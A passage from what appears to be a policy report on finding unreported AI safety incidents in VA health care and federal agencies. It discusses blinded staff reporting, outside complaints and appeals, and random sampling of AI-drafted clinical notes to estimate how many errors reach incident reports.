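### Ways to find the other incidents

Staff are more likely to report an error if they will not lose their jobs over it. The VA Office of Inspector General cites 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance recommends voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events, which would keep the reporter's identity out of the record.

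VA's plan includes penalties for inappropriate use of generative AI. Penalties may be needed for reckless behaviour, but they could also discourage staff from making useful reports. If a nurse finds an error in a note that a colleague wrote with an unapproved prompt, the nurse might have to choose between reporting it and protecting the colleague. VA could reduce this problem by not punishing honest mistakes that staff report promptly.

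Complaints from outside an agency do not depend on its staff admitting anything. But people can complain about AI only if they know the agency used it, and few high-impact entries in the federal inventory report an established appeal process. Complaints also reveal some errors better than others. Someone wrongly flagged by a fraud model has a reason to object, while a veteran whom a model wrongly scores as low risk for suicide may never learn that the score exists.

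Agencies should record complaints about decisions even if the person does not mention AI, and check whether a system in their inventory played a part. A rise in successful appeals soon after an office introduces a model would be a good reason to investigate, even if nobody who appealed blamed the software.

The hospital studies suggest a third method, which is to sample records and look for harm directly. For VA's chatbots, it could work like this:

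1. Tag every clinical note that staff draft with AI.
2. Draw a random sample, say 500 notes.
3. Have clinicians who did not write the notes compare them with the rest of the patient's record.
4. Count the serious errors and check how many of them appear in the incident reports.

If the reviewers found 20 serious errors and staff had reported two of them, the capture rate would be about 10%. Repeating the review each year would show whether a rise in reports came from more errors or from better reporting.

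Sampling works less well for rare errors. If one note in 1,000 has a serious error, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. An agency can reduce the problem by reviewing more of the riskiest records, such as notes for patients who were readmitted soon after leaving hospital. It would still need staff reports and complaints to find the rarest failures. Reviewers also cannot catch an error if every document they read contains it, as might happen if a clinician copied a chatbot's mistake from one note into the next.
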